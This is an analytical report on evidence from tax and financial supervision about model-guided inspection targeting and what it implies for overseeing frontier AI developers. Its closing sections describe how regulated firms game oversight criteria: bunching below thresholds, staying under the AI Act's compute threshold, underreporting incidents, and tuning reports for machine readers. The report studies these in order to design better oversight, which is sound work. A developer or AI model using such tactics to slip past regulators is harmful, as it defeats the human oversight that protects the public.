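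The IRS estimates that automating this step could bring in about $26.1 million in extra tax assessments a year, all from additional audits by 14 classifiers it moved to examination work. The estimate would be the same if the model were only as good as the classifiers, so it isn't evidence that the model chooses better. Better evidence comes from a controlled pilot in which the IRS compared the model with manual classification before adopting it.

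A second model chooses which individual returns to audit. The IRS was still piloting it when TIGTA reported, and had not decided whether to adopt it. The pilot found that the model would raise the tax assessed per hour of examination, but also the no-change rate, the share of audits that find nothing to correct. An authority would therefore probably adopt the model if it wanted revenue, but not if it mainly wanted to leave honest taxpayers alone.

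#### Companies and large partnerships

The third model, the Line Anomaly Recommender, covers corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million. Since March 2021 the IRS has used it to find cases suited to newly hired examiners. It also estimates every line of the return and scores the differences from the reported amounts. Human classifiers then review the model's output without seeing the scores, which should make it harder for them to defer to the model.

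The recommender replaced an older formula that had a poor record. An earlier TIGTA audit found that nearly 50% of the corporate returns examined under that formula in fiscal years 2015 to 2018 closed with no change. It is not known whether the new model does better, because the IRS division that uses it has no separate data on the results of the audits it selected. The IRS ran no randomised trial before deployment. It tested the model on past audits, which suffer from selective labels because they show results only for the returns the IRS chose to audit.

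The fourth model ranks large partnerships, which are the closest thing in American tax to frontier AI developers because they are few, rich and complicated, and the IRS has rarely audited them. A partnership can own other partnerships through many layers, so examiners struggle to trace who owes the tax. The IRS identified 1,617 potential large partnerships for tax year 2021. The model flagged outliers, such as unusually high expenses, and the IRS chose to examine 82 high-risk returns from partnerships with average assets of more than $10 billion. The IRS tested the model beforehand but did not pilot it, and none of the audits had produced results when TIGTA reported.

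IRS staff are reviewing a sample of the partnerships that the model classified as free of risk, a practice worth copying because it can show what the model misses. However, the IRS rejected a recommendation from Congress's audit office to create new codes to track the resources and results of these examinations. Without some such record, an authority may finish its audits and still not know which method selected the productive ones.

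The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) concluded that the IRS lacked sufficient processes to show whether its deployed models beat earlier methods or met their goals. The IRS had tested the models only before deployment. It agreed to create a measurement plan, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. The finding doesn't show that the models are bad, but the IRS, one of the world's best-documented tax authorities, has spent millions of dollars on them without being able to demonstrate a gain in practice.

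Even a measure as simple as the no-change rate, the share of closed audits that found nothing, can mislead while other audits are still open. TIGTA found high no-change rates for tax years 2017 to 2021, especially for corporations and partnerships, but IRS managers pointed out that audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. The rates for recent years should therefore fall as the harder cases finish. An AI oversight body could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If five of its ten inspections find nothing and close within three months, while the other five find breaches and take a year, its hit rate among closed inspections will be zero after six months and 50% once all ten have finished.

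### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

The most direct test of human selection against a model comes from Senegal, where tax inspectors chose every audit until 2018. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019), in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, registered a trial to find out whether inspectors should keep making these choices. Inspectors may know things about local firms that no database contains, but their freedom to choose also makes discrimination possible.

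In the study reported in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), each tax unit chose half the cases for full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and an algorithm chose the other half. For desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, inspectors and the algorithm chose equal shares and a lottery supplied the rest.

The algorithm combined firms' tax declarations with customs records, government contracts and reports from trading partners. It flagged discrepancies, such as a firm declaring lower sales than the other records implied, and anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. The researchers gave discrepancies more weight, because an anomaly may only mean that a firm is badly run or had a bad year. They added up each firm's scores for the past four years.

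They set the weights by judgment instead of training a machine-learning model. This let inspectors understand the score, and there were few digital records of past audits to train a model on. In an early experiment, a random forest predicted past evasion about as accurately as the simple score.

The latest version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that tax inspectors selected audits better than an algorithm did. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits chosen by the algorithm, and these audits detected 47% less evasion than those chosen by inspectors. The algorithm's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

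An earlier abstract by Bachas and colleagues gave the figures as 18 points and 89%. The 89% and the 47% may describe nearly the same gap, since if the algorithm detects 47% less than inspectors do, inspectors detect 1/0.53 = 1.89 times as much, or 89% more. The 47% figure is the one to use. The abstract of *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) also gives 47%. In a World Bank review also called *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the study's code and reproduced every table and figure in the main text.

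The abstract doesn't make clear whether the 47% counts audits that never took place as having detected nothing. If it does, the figure also depends on how many of the selected audits inspectors carried out. For example, if they had carried out 60% of their own choices and 43% of the algorithm's, and had found the same amount in every audit, the algorithm's half would have detected 28% less even though the algorithm ranked firms no worse than the inspectors did.

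#### Why the inspectors did better

Bachas and colleagues attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. They also estimate that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

Slides from the first year of the trial, by the research programme that funded the work (EDI, 2018), support the first explanation. They give average risk scores for 779 desk audits. Only 33 firms were chosen by both the algorithm and the inspectors. Cases chosen only by the algorithm had an average score of 95, compared with 33 for those chosen only by inspectors and 25 for those chosen at random. By the algorithm's measure, inspectors chose firms barely riskier than a random draw. Since they detected more evasion over the whole trial, they were probably using information that the score didn't contain.

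The inspectors also chose bigger firms. In the 2022 analysis, which used incomplete audit results, the firms they selected declared 53% more turnover on average than the firms the algorithm selected, while evasion as a share of turnover was about the same in both groups. At the same rate of evasion, auditing a bigger firm brings in more money, so part of the inspectors' advantage may have come simply from choosing large firms. The algorithm's score added up suspicious signs. A score that predicted the amount of evasion could also have favored large firms.

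Only about 28% of taxpayers appeared in any third-party records. The 2022 analysis found that the algorithm was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with such records, and less likely at firms without them. In AI oversight, too, a selection model might be most useful where a regulator can check a developer's statements against outside records, such as a cloud provider's bills or an independent tester's results.

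The inspectors' reluctance is harder to interpret. They knew which cases they had not chosen, because their spreadsheets labelled those cases "New methods". The researchers put each inspector's cases in random order but could not make anyone follow it. Inspectors generally preferred larger firms, but at almost every firm size they were less likely to start the algorithm's cases than their own. The trial therefore measures what happens when an authority gives a model to staff who prefer their own choices. That is useful to know before buying a model, but the trial doesn't cleanly test how well the model ranks firms.

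Offering the model as an aid did not help much either. For some desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors the combined data on the firm or a list of its main risks. In the preliminary results, inspectors became more likely to start these audits but recovered no more from them.

Models do better at some other tasks in the same country. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared officials with algorithms at valuing property for tax in Senegal's capital. The algorithms were significantly more accurate, and a system that followed fixed rules throughout did better than one that combined rules with officials' judgment. The officials did worse because they had limited knowledge, not because they colluded with owners. Models probably do better here than in audits because owners can't easily hide a building's size or location, while tax evaders try to hide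 what the model has to predict, as would a developer concealing a failed safety test.

### Gains that exist only in simulations

Studies that favour models often estimate what a model would have achieved rather than letting it choose audits. Battaglini and colleagues did this with Italian tax records and found that replacing the least productive tenth of audits with a model's choices would detect considerably more evasion. In Pakistan, *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) used several kinds of machine learning to estimate how much revenue an audit of each taxpayer would recover immediately, how it would affect tax paid in later years, and what it would cost. An authority can use these estimates to rank taxpayers by the total benefit of an audit, which comes closer to predicting what an inspection would change.

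Pakistan's audits also show why the hit rate can be a poor guide. When the country chose firms entirely at random over three years, 80% of those audited were evading tax. A perfect model could raise the hit rate only to 100%, so nearly all the possible gain lies in finding the firms that owe the most.

A simulation assumes that auditors will carry out the model's cases as diligently as their own, and that the authority will act on what they find. The first assumption failed in Senegal, and the second seems to have failed in Delhi, in a field trial by Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues. They trained a model to find bogus firms, which exist only on paper and help real firms evade value-added tax. Inspectors confirmed that the model was good at finding them, but the inspections did not significantly increase the number of registrations cancelled or the tax recovered.

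### How the choice of objective created a racial disparity

The study by Elzayn and colleagues is also partly a simulation, but it starts from real audits. It found that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, and checked their method against a smaller group whose race they knew.

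Much of the difference arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others. It audited Black claimants more often even than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

To find out why, they treated the random audits as a small population with known audit results, and chose the same share of claimants from it under different rules. Two rules targeted overclaimed credits, the publicly stated aim of the IRS's main programme for EITC audits, and two targeted all unpaid tax. Each pair consisted of a random forest and an "oracle", an imaginary selector given the result of every audit in advance.

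| Rule for choosing EITC audits | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Audits that find underpaid tax | Average found per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicting overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | 89.1% | $5,952 |
| Model predicting all unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | 90.2% | $10,164 |
| Oracle for overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | 100% | $9,595 |
| Oracle for all unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | 100% | $22,578 |

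The first model nearly reproduces the real disparity and the second reverses it, because they find different mistakes. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. This error is more common among Black claimants, possibly because the rules fit unmarried families badly. Business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit owe the largest amounts of unpaid tax, and they are disproportionately not Black.

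The objective explains only part of the racial gap in audit rates. With perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.75 for the model and 1.96 in reality. Uneven prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who can claim a child, and the father's identity is missing more often when the child is claimed by a Black taxpayer.

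The two models have almost the same hit rate, but the one that looks for all unpaid tax finds 71% more money per audit. It therefore seems better for both revenue and fairness, though it is much more expensive to use. An EITC audit costs the IRS about $370 if the taxpayer has substantial business income and $23 if not. Switching to this model would raise the share of the more expensive audits from 3% to 93%, and the average cost per audit from about $33 to $345.

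Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. This is right if the IRS gets a larger budget, but with a fixed budget it could afford only about a tenth as many audits. Each would have to yield more than $50,000 to match the overclaimed credits the cheap audits could detect. A comparison of selection methods should therefore hold inspectors' time constant, not the number of inspections. An AI oversight body should not count a week spent testing a frontier model and an hour spent checking for a missing form as one inspection each.

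Officials can also check for unintended disparities before they inspect anyone. They could rank the same developers by the chance of a breach, by expected harm and by missing paperwork, then see whether small or foreign companies rank higher on one list than on the others. If Chinese developers filled the top of only the missing-paperwork list, officials would know that using that list would direct inspections mainly at those companies.

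### Whether an audit changes later behaviour

A tax audit can pay for itself long after it closes if the taxpayer becomes more honest. But laboratory experiments have also found a "bomb-crater" effect, in which people who have just been audited assume they are safe from another audit and report less income.

Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans using returns for tax year 2014. More than 3,000 had a face-to-face audit and almost 14,000 had an audit by post. The researchers weighted the unaudited taxpayers to resemble the audited ones on more than 200 characteristics, including the IRS's risk score, and then compared how each group's reported tax changed.

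Face-to-face audits that began before the taxpayer had filed the next return raised reported tax by an average of 42% over the following two years. Those that began later raised it by about 21%. Postal audits that began that early reduced reported tax by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second, while later ones raised it by 26% in the first year after the audit. The pattern was similar for earlier audit years.

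Nobody knows why timing matters so much for postal audits. Beer and colleagues ruled out differences in the issues that early and late audits covered, and suspect a psychological cause. In a survey of people who had received a postal audit, most said they had never been audited, which may help explain why postal audits are generally weak. The comparison isn't randomised, so people selected for audit may still have differed from the others in ways that the 200 characteristics miss.

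Postal audits are popular because they are cheap, costing $564 each on average against $6,418 for face-to-face ones. The AI Office faces a similar choice between sending a written request for information and testing the model. The tax evidence suggests that a letter may not always improve behaviour, though an AI developer with lawyers to answer the AI Office is less likely to overlook a letter than a self-employed taxpayer is.

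This study shows what audits do to later compliance, but not whether a model chooses better than a person. The studies differ in which claims they test:

| Study | Breaches found more often | More money per audit | Better compliance later | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGTA, on the IRS's pilot selection model | No | Yes, per hour of work | Not tested | Pilot |
| Bachas and colleagues, algorithm against inspectors | No | No | Not tested | Field experiment |
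| Elzayn and colleagues, all unpaid tax against overclaimed credits | About equal | Yes | Not tested | Simulation using random audits |
| Lacoste and Farooq, targeting by estimated effects | Not the aim | Estimated | Estimated | Statistical estimates |
| Beer and colleagues, audit against no audit | Not tested | Not tested | Depends on the type of audit and its timing | Matched comparison |

### Running the comparison on AI developers

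An AI oversight body could copy the Senegalese design and let officials choose half of its inspections and a model the other half, but it would take too long to learn which chose better. If officials found a breach in 25% of their inspections and the model in 50%, the body would need about 55 inspections of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At six inspections a year in total, that would take about 18 years.

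Comparing safety claims would be much faster. On each visit, an official and the model could each choose five claims to test. Six visits a year would produce 30 results for each method, so the body would have its 55 in about two years. It might need longer, because claims from one developer tend to be true or false together. If both methods chose the same claim, inspectors could test it once and count the result for both.

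The Senegalese trial and the IRS's corporate model suggest several precautions. The official should write down the five choices before seeing any risk scores, and the inspectors who test the claims should not know who chose which. Otherwise they may work harder on their colleague's choices, as the Senegalese inspectors seem to have done with their own. The body should also record how many hours each claim took to test and how serious each false claim was.

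This would not show whether the model is good at choosing which developers to inspect. To test that, officials could have it rank developers for several years without acting on the rankings, and store each year's list next to their own. When something other than an inspection, such as a whistleblower or an accident, revealed a serious failure at a developer, they could check which list had ranked that developer higher.

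## What financial supervisors' models have achieved

A tax authority chooses among millions of taxpayers and may never meet most of them, while a bank supervisor deals with the same few hundred banks year after year. The supervisor receives their accounts every month or quarter, knows their risk managers, and will visit nearly all of them sooner or later. It can tell without a model that a large bank deserves attention, but it needs to know which bank to call this week and which loans or committee minutes to read when it visits.

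Financial supervisors now use models both to find banks that are likely to have problems and to examine banks' records. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) gives several examples. The US Federal Reserve analyses hundreds of variables from banks' accounts to find the banks where problems are most likely to emerge. The Bank of Spain's software searches a bank's credit files for loans that the bank may have wrongly classed as healthy. The central banks of Italy and Thailand have tools that analyse the minutes of board meetings.

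Frontier AI developers are more like large banks than taxpayers, because there are few of them and they talk to the AI Office regularly. But banks must report the same figures in the same format, which makes them easy to compare by computer, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to put in a system card.

A model that predicts trouble well may still fail to improve supervision if it flags only the banks that supervisors already worry about, or if nobody acts on its flags. Even a model that picks banks badly will seem to help if a call from a supervisor makes any bank more careful.

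### The SEC's tools for finding suspects

*Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) describes three tools that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was using in 2019 and 2020. The SEC used two of them to look for insider trading, which is trading on important information that the public doesn't yet have.

The search starts with the notices that companies must file after important events such as a merger or the dismissal of a chief executive. One algorithm sorts the notices by topic and another flags events that may deserve investigation. An SEC examiner reviews the flagged events and decides whether to ask brokers to report who traded the company's shares, when and at what price. The two main tools analyse the traders only after this step. ARTEMIS looks for repeat offenders by searching for anomalies in a database of more than six billion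 trading records, and ATLAS looks for first-time offenders.

ATLAS can be trained without confirmed cases of insider trading. It learns what ordinary trading looks like from traders who lost money on a trade, then flags traders who made money and behaved differently. This makes sense because people who know the news in advance seldom lose. An AI oversight body could try something similar by training a model on safety claims that outside testers had confirmed, then flagging new claims that developers support in an unusual way, for example with far fewer details about the test.

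The third tool reads the forms that investment advisers file about their business, fees and conflicts of interest. The SEC oversaw more than 13,200 advisers, far too many to examine closely. The tool extracts the text, groups similar documents, and uses a random forest to rate each adviser as high, medium or low risk. It passes the high-risk advisers to enforcement staff, along with the weight the model gave each feature.

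Staff were free to ignore all three tools, and a bare "high risk" label on a document dozens of pages long often failed to persuade them. They wanted to know which section had caused the rating, and why. The SEC's weights did not show this, because they measured how much each feature helps to sort advisers in general, not why one adviser scored high. A language model that reads safety documents could quote the passage on which it based each answer.

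It is unclear whether the tools find more wrongdoing than staff would find without them. Engstrom and Ho point out that the SEC has no equivalent of the IRS's random audits. ARTEMIS and ATLAS learn only from trades that staff have already asked about. The adviser model learns from the forms of advisers whom staff have referred for enforcement, so it could score well in testing by reproducing past referrals. In 2016 the SEC approved a central record of every order and trade, which would let the tools analyze the whole market but would not show which traders had broken the law.

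### What Brazilian banks did after an alert

There is better evidence from Brazil that this kind of software can change what firms do. The central bank inspects each institution on site every one to three years, and since the end of 2010 it has also used software to monitor them all continuously. The software compares each bank with its own past, so a steep fall in capital can trigger an alert even if the bank still has more than the legal minimum. It also compares the bank with similar banks and checks whether its figures agree with each other. For example, the deposits at a bank's branches should add up to the total that the parent company reports.

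An analyst looks into each alert and passes it to the supervisors responsible for the bank, who decide what to do. They may visit the bank or just exchange a few emails. They impose no penalty and announce nothing. Banks resolve half of the cases within 25 days.

Degryse and colleagues, one of whom works at the central bank, studied 1,285 banks and other business lenders. Supervisors acted on an alert at 204 of them at least once between 2010 and 2022. The researchers compared changes in these banks' accounts over the next two years with changes in other banks' accounts over the same period. For example, if problem loans rose from 4% to 5% of assets at the flagged banks and from 4% to 4.2% at the others, the estimated effect of the alert and the supervisors' response would be 0.8 percentage points.

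After supervisors contacted them, flagged banks reported about 20% more problem loans and set aside about 20% more to cover losses. They did not lend less overall, but they became stricter with customers who were behind on payments. Compared with other customers, these borrowers got 3% to 5% less credit, paid interest rates about 10% higher, and had about 15% less time to repay. Their employment and revenue fell by about 1%.

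Very few of the alerts concerned lending, so supervisors were not simply pointing out bad loans. Degryse and colleagues think banks became more careful because they realised how much the central bank could see. Supervisors had not contacted other banks in the same municipality, but those banks also reported 12% more problem loans. AI developers might react similarly if they heard that the AI Office had questioned a competitor about missing incident reports.

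#### Whether the alerts caused the change

The central bank did not choose banks at random. The flagged banks were larger and less profitable on average, and had thinner capital. A bank whose loans were going bad might have triggered an alert and then reported the bad loans anyway.

The researchers tested for this in several ways. Flagged and unflagged banks followed similar trends in the nine months before an alert. The increase in reported problem loans remained when they compared flagged banks only with similar unflagged ones, and it disappeared when they gave the alerts false dates. These tests don't rule out a sudden deterioration that began in the same month as the alert.

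The most convincing evidence comes from borrowers who had loans from several banks. After an alert, flagged banks lowered the credit ratings of their riskiest borrowers, which brought those ratings closer to the ones unflagged banks gave the same borrowers. A borrower's finances are the same whichever bank rates them, so the flagged banks' ratings had probably been too generous.

The study still doesn't show that the software chooses banks well. It compares banks that had an alert and a call from a supervisor with banks that had neither, so a call prompted by a supervisor's hunch might have worked just as well. The effects came mainly from cases handled by experienced supervisors, which suggests the quality of the conversation mattered.

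The effect on reporting also faded and was no longer statistically significant after 15 to 18 months. A frontier developer can release several models in that time, so the AI Office would have to keep asking.

Still, it is encouraging that such light contact worked at all, since American taxpayers who got an early audit by post went on to report less income. One possible reason for the difference is that banks, like AI developers, know they will hear from the same supervisor again, while taxpayers may never hear from the tax authority again.

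Full inspections seem to achieve more. Degryse and colleagues cite two studies in which banks cut credit to unproductive borrowers by 20% and 60% after inspectors examined their loans in detail. The 60% figure comes from Italy, where the central bank chose banks for inspection more or less at random, so the choice of banks is less likely to explain the result. But an Italian inspection took a team 66 days on average, while a supervisor can write an email in an hour. An AI oversight body could respond to most alerts with questions and inspect only where the answers are poor.

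### What extra hours of supervision achieve

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) measures the value of supervisors' attention, whether or not a model directs it. It uses the hours that Federal Reserve staff recorded between 1998 and 2014 at about 770 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), each with more than $1 billion in assets.

Federal Reserve supervisors spent about 1,500 hours a year on the average bank, and about three times as many on banks with more than $10 billion in assets. If a full-time supervisor works 1,900 hours a year, each of these large banks received the equivalent of about 2.4 full-time supervisors on average. Stationing two evaluators at each frontier AI laboratory would therefore roughly match the staffing for an average large bank, though the very largest banks probably received far more.

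Supervisors spend more time on banks in trouble, so a simple comparison of hours and outcomes could make it look as if supervision caused the trouble. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore looked for differences in hours that had nothing to do with a bank's own condition. The Federal Reserve has 12 districts, each with its own staff, so a bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more. The largest bank in a district gets more attention than a bank of the same size in a district with a larger one. Small, simple banks with good ratings need an examination only every other year, so their hours rise and fall with the calendar. All three methods gave consistent results.

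Doubling the hours supervisors spent on a bank lowered its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3% to 3.0%. For the riskiest banks, the reduction was 8 points. Severe stress meant that a bank failed or received one of the two worst ratings. Supervisors award those ratings, which could have distorted the result, but the researchers found similarly large effects on failures and on very low profits. The gap between risky banks and others would be smaller per added hour, because risky banks already receive more hours and doubling them therefore adds more hours.

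Supervisors spent more time on riskier banks, but Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that they responded to risk about 30% less strongly than they would have if they had cared equally about safe and risky banks. This estimate depends on the researchers' own model of what supervisors want. The researchers suggest that supervisors may overestimate the tiny chance that a safe bank will fail, or underestimate the larger chance that a risky one will. A selection model might correct such errors, but the researchers didn't test whether one would do better.

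Extra attention for one bank can also leave less for another. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half. Adjusted for bank size and rating, supervisory hours nearly doubled at large banks but fell by more than a fifth at small ones. Researchers estimate that this shift raised risk at small banks by more than it lowered risk at large ones, so the average bank became riskier. The Federal Reserve may still have been right, because the failure of one large bank can do more damage than the failure of many small ones.

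Eisenbach (2016) described a similar pattern in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York blog post. When distressed banks need more supervision, supervisors take the extra hours from small banks, not large ones. The AI Office's safety team is small, so investigating OpenAI and Anthropic may well have left it less time for other developers, and it would be worth recording which ones.

### How authorities judge their own tools

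Financial authorities call these tools "suptech" (supervisory technology), a term that covers dashboards and data-collection systems as well as selection models. *Making Suptech Work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 171 authorities had at least one tool in use by 2024, up from 54 in 2022. A later count in CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* puts the number at 197, including 85% of the authorities in advanced economies.

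Few authorities know whether the tools improve supervision. Prenio (2024), in *Peering through the hype*, surveyed 32 authorities for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, and found that 72% assessed whether their tools had succeeded. Nearly all of that group looked at how much staff used a tool, and more than a third looked at the time it saved. Only a small minority counted the problems it had found, so a popular tool could count as a success even if it had never found one.

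Fifty-three percent of the authorities had a tool they considered critical, meaning that staff could not do part of their work without it. The most common critical tools were those that assess financial risk, although fewer than half of the authorities with any successful tool had succeeded with this kind. Prenio found that critical tools tend to solve a problem staff already have, fit into existing systems, and draw on detailed data. He advises authorities to improve their data collection before they buy tools to analyse the data. For the AI Office, this would mean first asking every developer to report incidents and test results on a common form.

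Research on suptech also often measures only adoption. Gambacorta and colleagues found that authorities with institution-wide strategies for digital transformation, data and suptech used about 20 more tools on average. This finding doesn't show whether authorities with more tools catch more problems or prevent more bank failures.

Surveys from 2026 show that financial supervisors are rapidly adopting AI, mostly for simple tasks. In Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), about three-quarters of 35 authorities said they used AI for supervision, up from 24% a year earlier, and the most common use was summarising documents. In a University of Cambridge survey covered in The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*, only two in ten regulators described their adoption of AI as advanced.

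Efficiency and timeliness were the main reasons that 49 securities regulators gave for adopting suptech, according to XBRL International's *IOSCO maps the rise of SupTech, and AI's appetite for good data* (2026). The Financial Stability Institute, the BIS's training and research institute, has begun to ask for a different standard. Its *High expectation but low integration* (August 2026) found that almost half of the authorities it surveyed still had fragmented computer systems, and argued that authorities should judge the integration of those systems mainly by how well they supervise afterwards.

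#### Language models that help choose firms

*Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) surveyed 42 authorities about generative AI. Twelve were already using it for supervision, mostly to draft, summarise or translate documents. Only one had made it a necessary step in a supervisory process. The authorities' main difficulties were inaccurate answers and staff who did not accept the tools.

One of the tools comes close to what an AI oversight body would need. Each year, payment companies must send their supervisor an external auditor's report on whether they follow the rules. The reports are long and come in formats ranging from scanned pages to slides. The tool extracts the text, and a language model summarises it by topic and classifies how well the company complies. Supervisors use the results to decide which companies to examine next and which may need enforcement action.

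Another authority is developing a tool to review banks' recovery plans, which set out how a bank would survive a severe crisis. The tool checks whether a plan contains the required elements, gives reasons for its findings, and marks what a supervisor should look at more closely. The supervisor makes the final evaluation. An AI developer's safety framework is similar because it also describes what a company promises to do in an emergency that may never happen.

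Prenio does not report how often the payment companies that the first tool highlights turn out to be breaking the rules. The reports that the tool uses are better material than system cards because an outside auditor wrote them. The annual third-party audits that Illinois requires of AI developers could provide similar material.

### Testing the choice and the contact separately

No study of financial supervision compares supervision guided by a model with the same amount of supervision guided by staff. The Senegalese trial made this comparison for tax, and it is the one that matters most to a regulator deciding whether to adopt a selection model. Nobody has checked the predictions of the SEC's tools against a random sample. The Federal Reserve study shows that supervisory attention helps, but people decided where to direct it. In Brazil a model directed the extra attention, but the study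 compared this with giving no extra attention.

*Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to fill this gap. An agency would set aside a random sample of cases for staff to decide without the tool, then compare the results with those of the other cases. The comparison could also show whether staff who see the tool's output have stopped using their own judgment.

An AI oversight body could test the effect of contact in a similar way. Suppose a model compares developers' system cards with their incident reports and finds 50 minor discrepancies a year. The body could ask developers about a random 25 immediately and wait three months before asking about the rest. If developers corrected 30% of discrepancies unprompted and 70% after a question, about 24 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The body could have an answer in little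 more than a year, far sooner than by comparing hit rates.

Officials would have to leave serious discrepancies out of the experiment and act on them at once. In such a small industry, developers in the waiting group might hear about the questions and correct their own documents early, as Brazil's unflagged banks seem to have done. The experiment would then underestimate the effect of the questions, so a disappointing result would not prove them useless.

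## How firms change what they report or do when they know the criteria

If an oversight body asks a developer why its system card doesn't match its incident reports, the developer can correct the card or fix the safety problem behind the mismatch. Either might lower its risk score. A developer that knows the targeting criteria can do either before the body asks.

Suppose a developer's inspection score rises when it trains a very large model, reports many security incidents or fails a test during a visit. The developer could lower its score by making its systems more secure, which is the only response the regulator wants. It could also train a slightly smaller model that falls outside the rules, stop recording minor incidents, or assign extra staff to check the model's answers in the week of the visit. Each of these would also lower the score, and the score alone doesn't show which one happened.

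### Leaving the regulated group

Spain's tax authority has a special unit for firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the authority, but tax rates and paperwork are the same on both sides of the limit, so crossing it mainly brings closer scrutiny. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) studies how firms respond, using company accounts from 1995 to 2007 for more than 80% of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million.

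An unusually large number of firms reported revenue just under the €6 million limit, a pattern economists call bunching. If firms ignored the limit, their number would fall smoothly as revenue rises. By comparing the real distribution with a smooth one, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimated that firms lowered their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or 1.6%. The firms that bunched lowered it by between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

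These firms could have sold less or only reported selling less. If they had simply sold less, their spending on both materials and wages should have been low relative to revenue. Just below the limit, wages were low but spending on materials was high, as it would be if firms were hiding sales or overstating purchases. This pattern is hard to explain without some misreporting, though it can't prove what any particular firm did.

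Bunching was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops and restaurants, whose sales to the public leave fewer records. Scrutiny is more effective when records are good, so firms with good records have more reason to avoid it.

#### The compute threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a developer below that threshold generally avoids the heaviest duties. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer could stop training slightly short of that and lose little capability.

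A model may fall below the threshold for reasons other than avoiding the law. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, so it had good reason to use less computing power regardless of European law.

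No public evidence shows that any developer has kept a model under the threshold to escape the Act, but bunching just below it would be hard to see among so few models. Suppose 12 models were trained with between half and twice the threshold amount of compute. Without avoidance, about six would fall on each side. Nine or more would fall below the threshold by chance about 7% of the time, so a split of nine to three would be weak evidence of avoidance. Many developers also don't publish their training compute, and errors in outsiders' estimates would make any bunching harder to see.

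Under the Act, developers gain less by staying below the threshold, because the Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. The AI Office could also check a developer's reported compute against its chip purchases and cloud bills. A similar comparison with spending on materials cast doubt on the Spanish firms' reported revenue.

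### Changing the inputs but not the risk

The best evidence on documents written for machine readers comes from American companies' annual and quarterly reports. Investors increasingly use software to read these reports and judge whether their tone is positive or negative. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) asked whether companies had begun to write for the software.

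The study used the SEC's download records to estimate how many of a report's readers were machines. It counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. The study then used a change in how software measures tone. Researchers and investors had long counted negative words with a general-purpose dictionary from Harvard. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and it became a leading source for algorithms that measure tone. A company writing for software would start avoiding the words on the new list, but would have no new reason to avoid words that were only in the Harvard dictionary.

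After 2011, companies that expected many machine readers cut their use of words on the new list, compared with companies that expected few. They did not cut words on the Harvard list in the same way. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2011, so the cut probably wasn't just the result of better years at the companies with many machine readers.

NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* found a small effect: the share of negative words in a company's report fell by 0.1 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in machine downloads, or about 30 words in a report of 30,000. But companies seem to have adapted as the software changed. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, negative tone as measured by BERT fell more at companies whose investors used AI. In a separate sample of 43,462 recorded conference calls, Cao and colleagues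 found that managers sounded more positive when they could expect more machine listeners.

Some of the changes were harmless or even useful. For example, companies with many machine readers also made their tables and numbers easier for software to extract. The study shows that a report's tone score can improve because the writer knows how tone is measured, but it doesn't show that companies hid any particular piece of bad news.

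If the oversight body scores documents such as system cards with a publicly available language model, developers can test their drafts on it before publishing. Training the selection model on old documents won't prepare it for this because, as Cao and colleagues point out, the writers of those documents weren't yet responding to the model.

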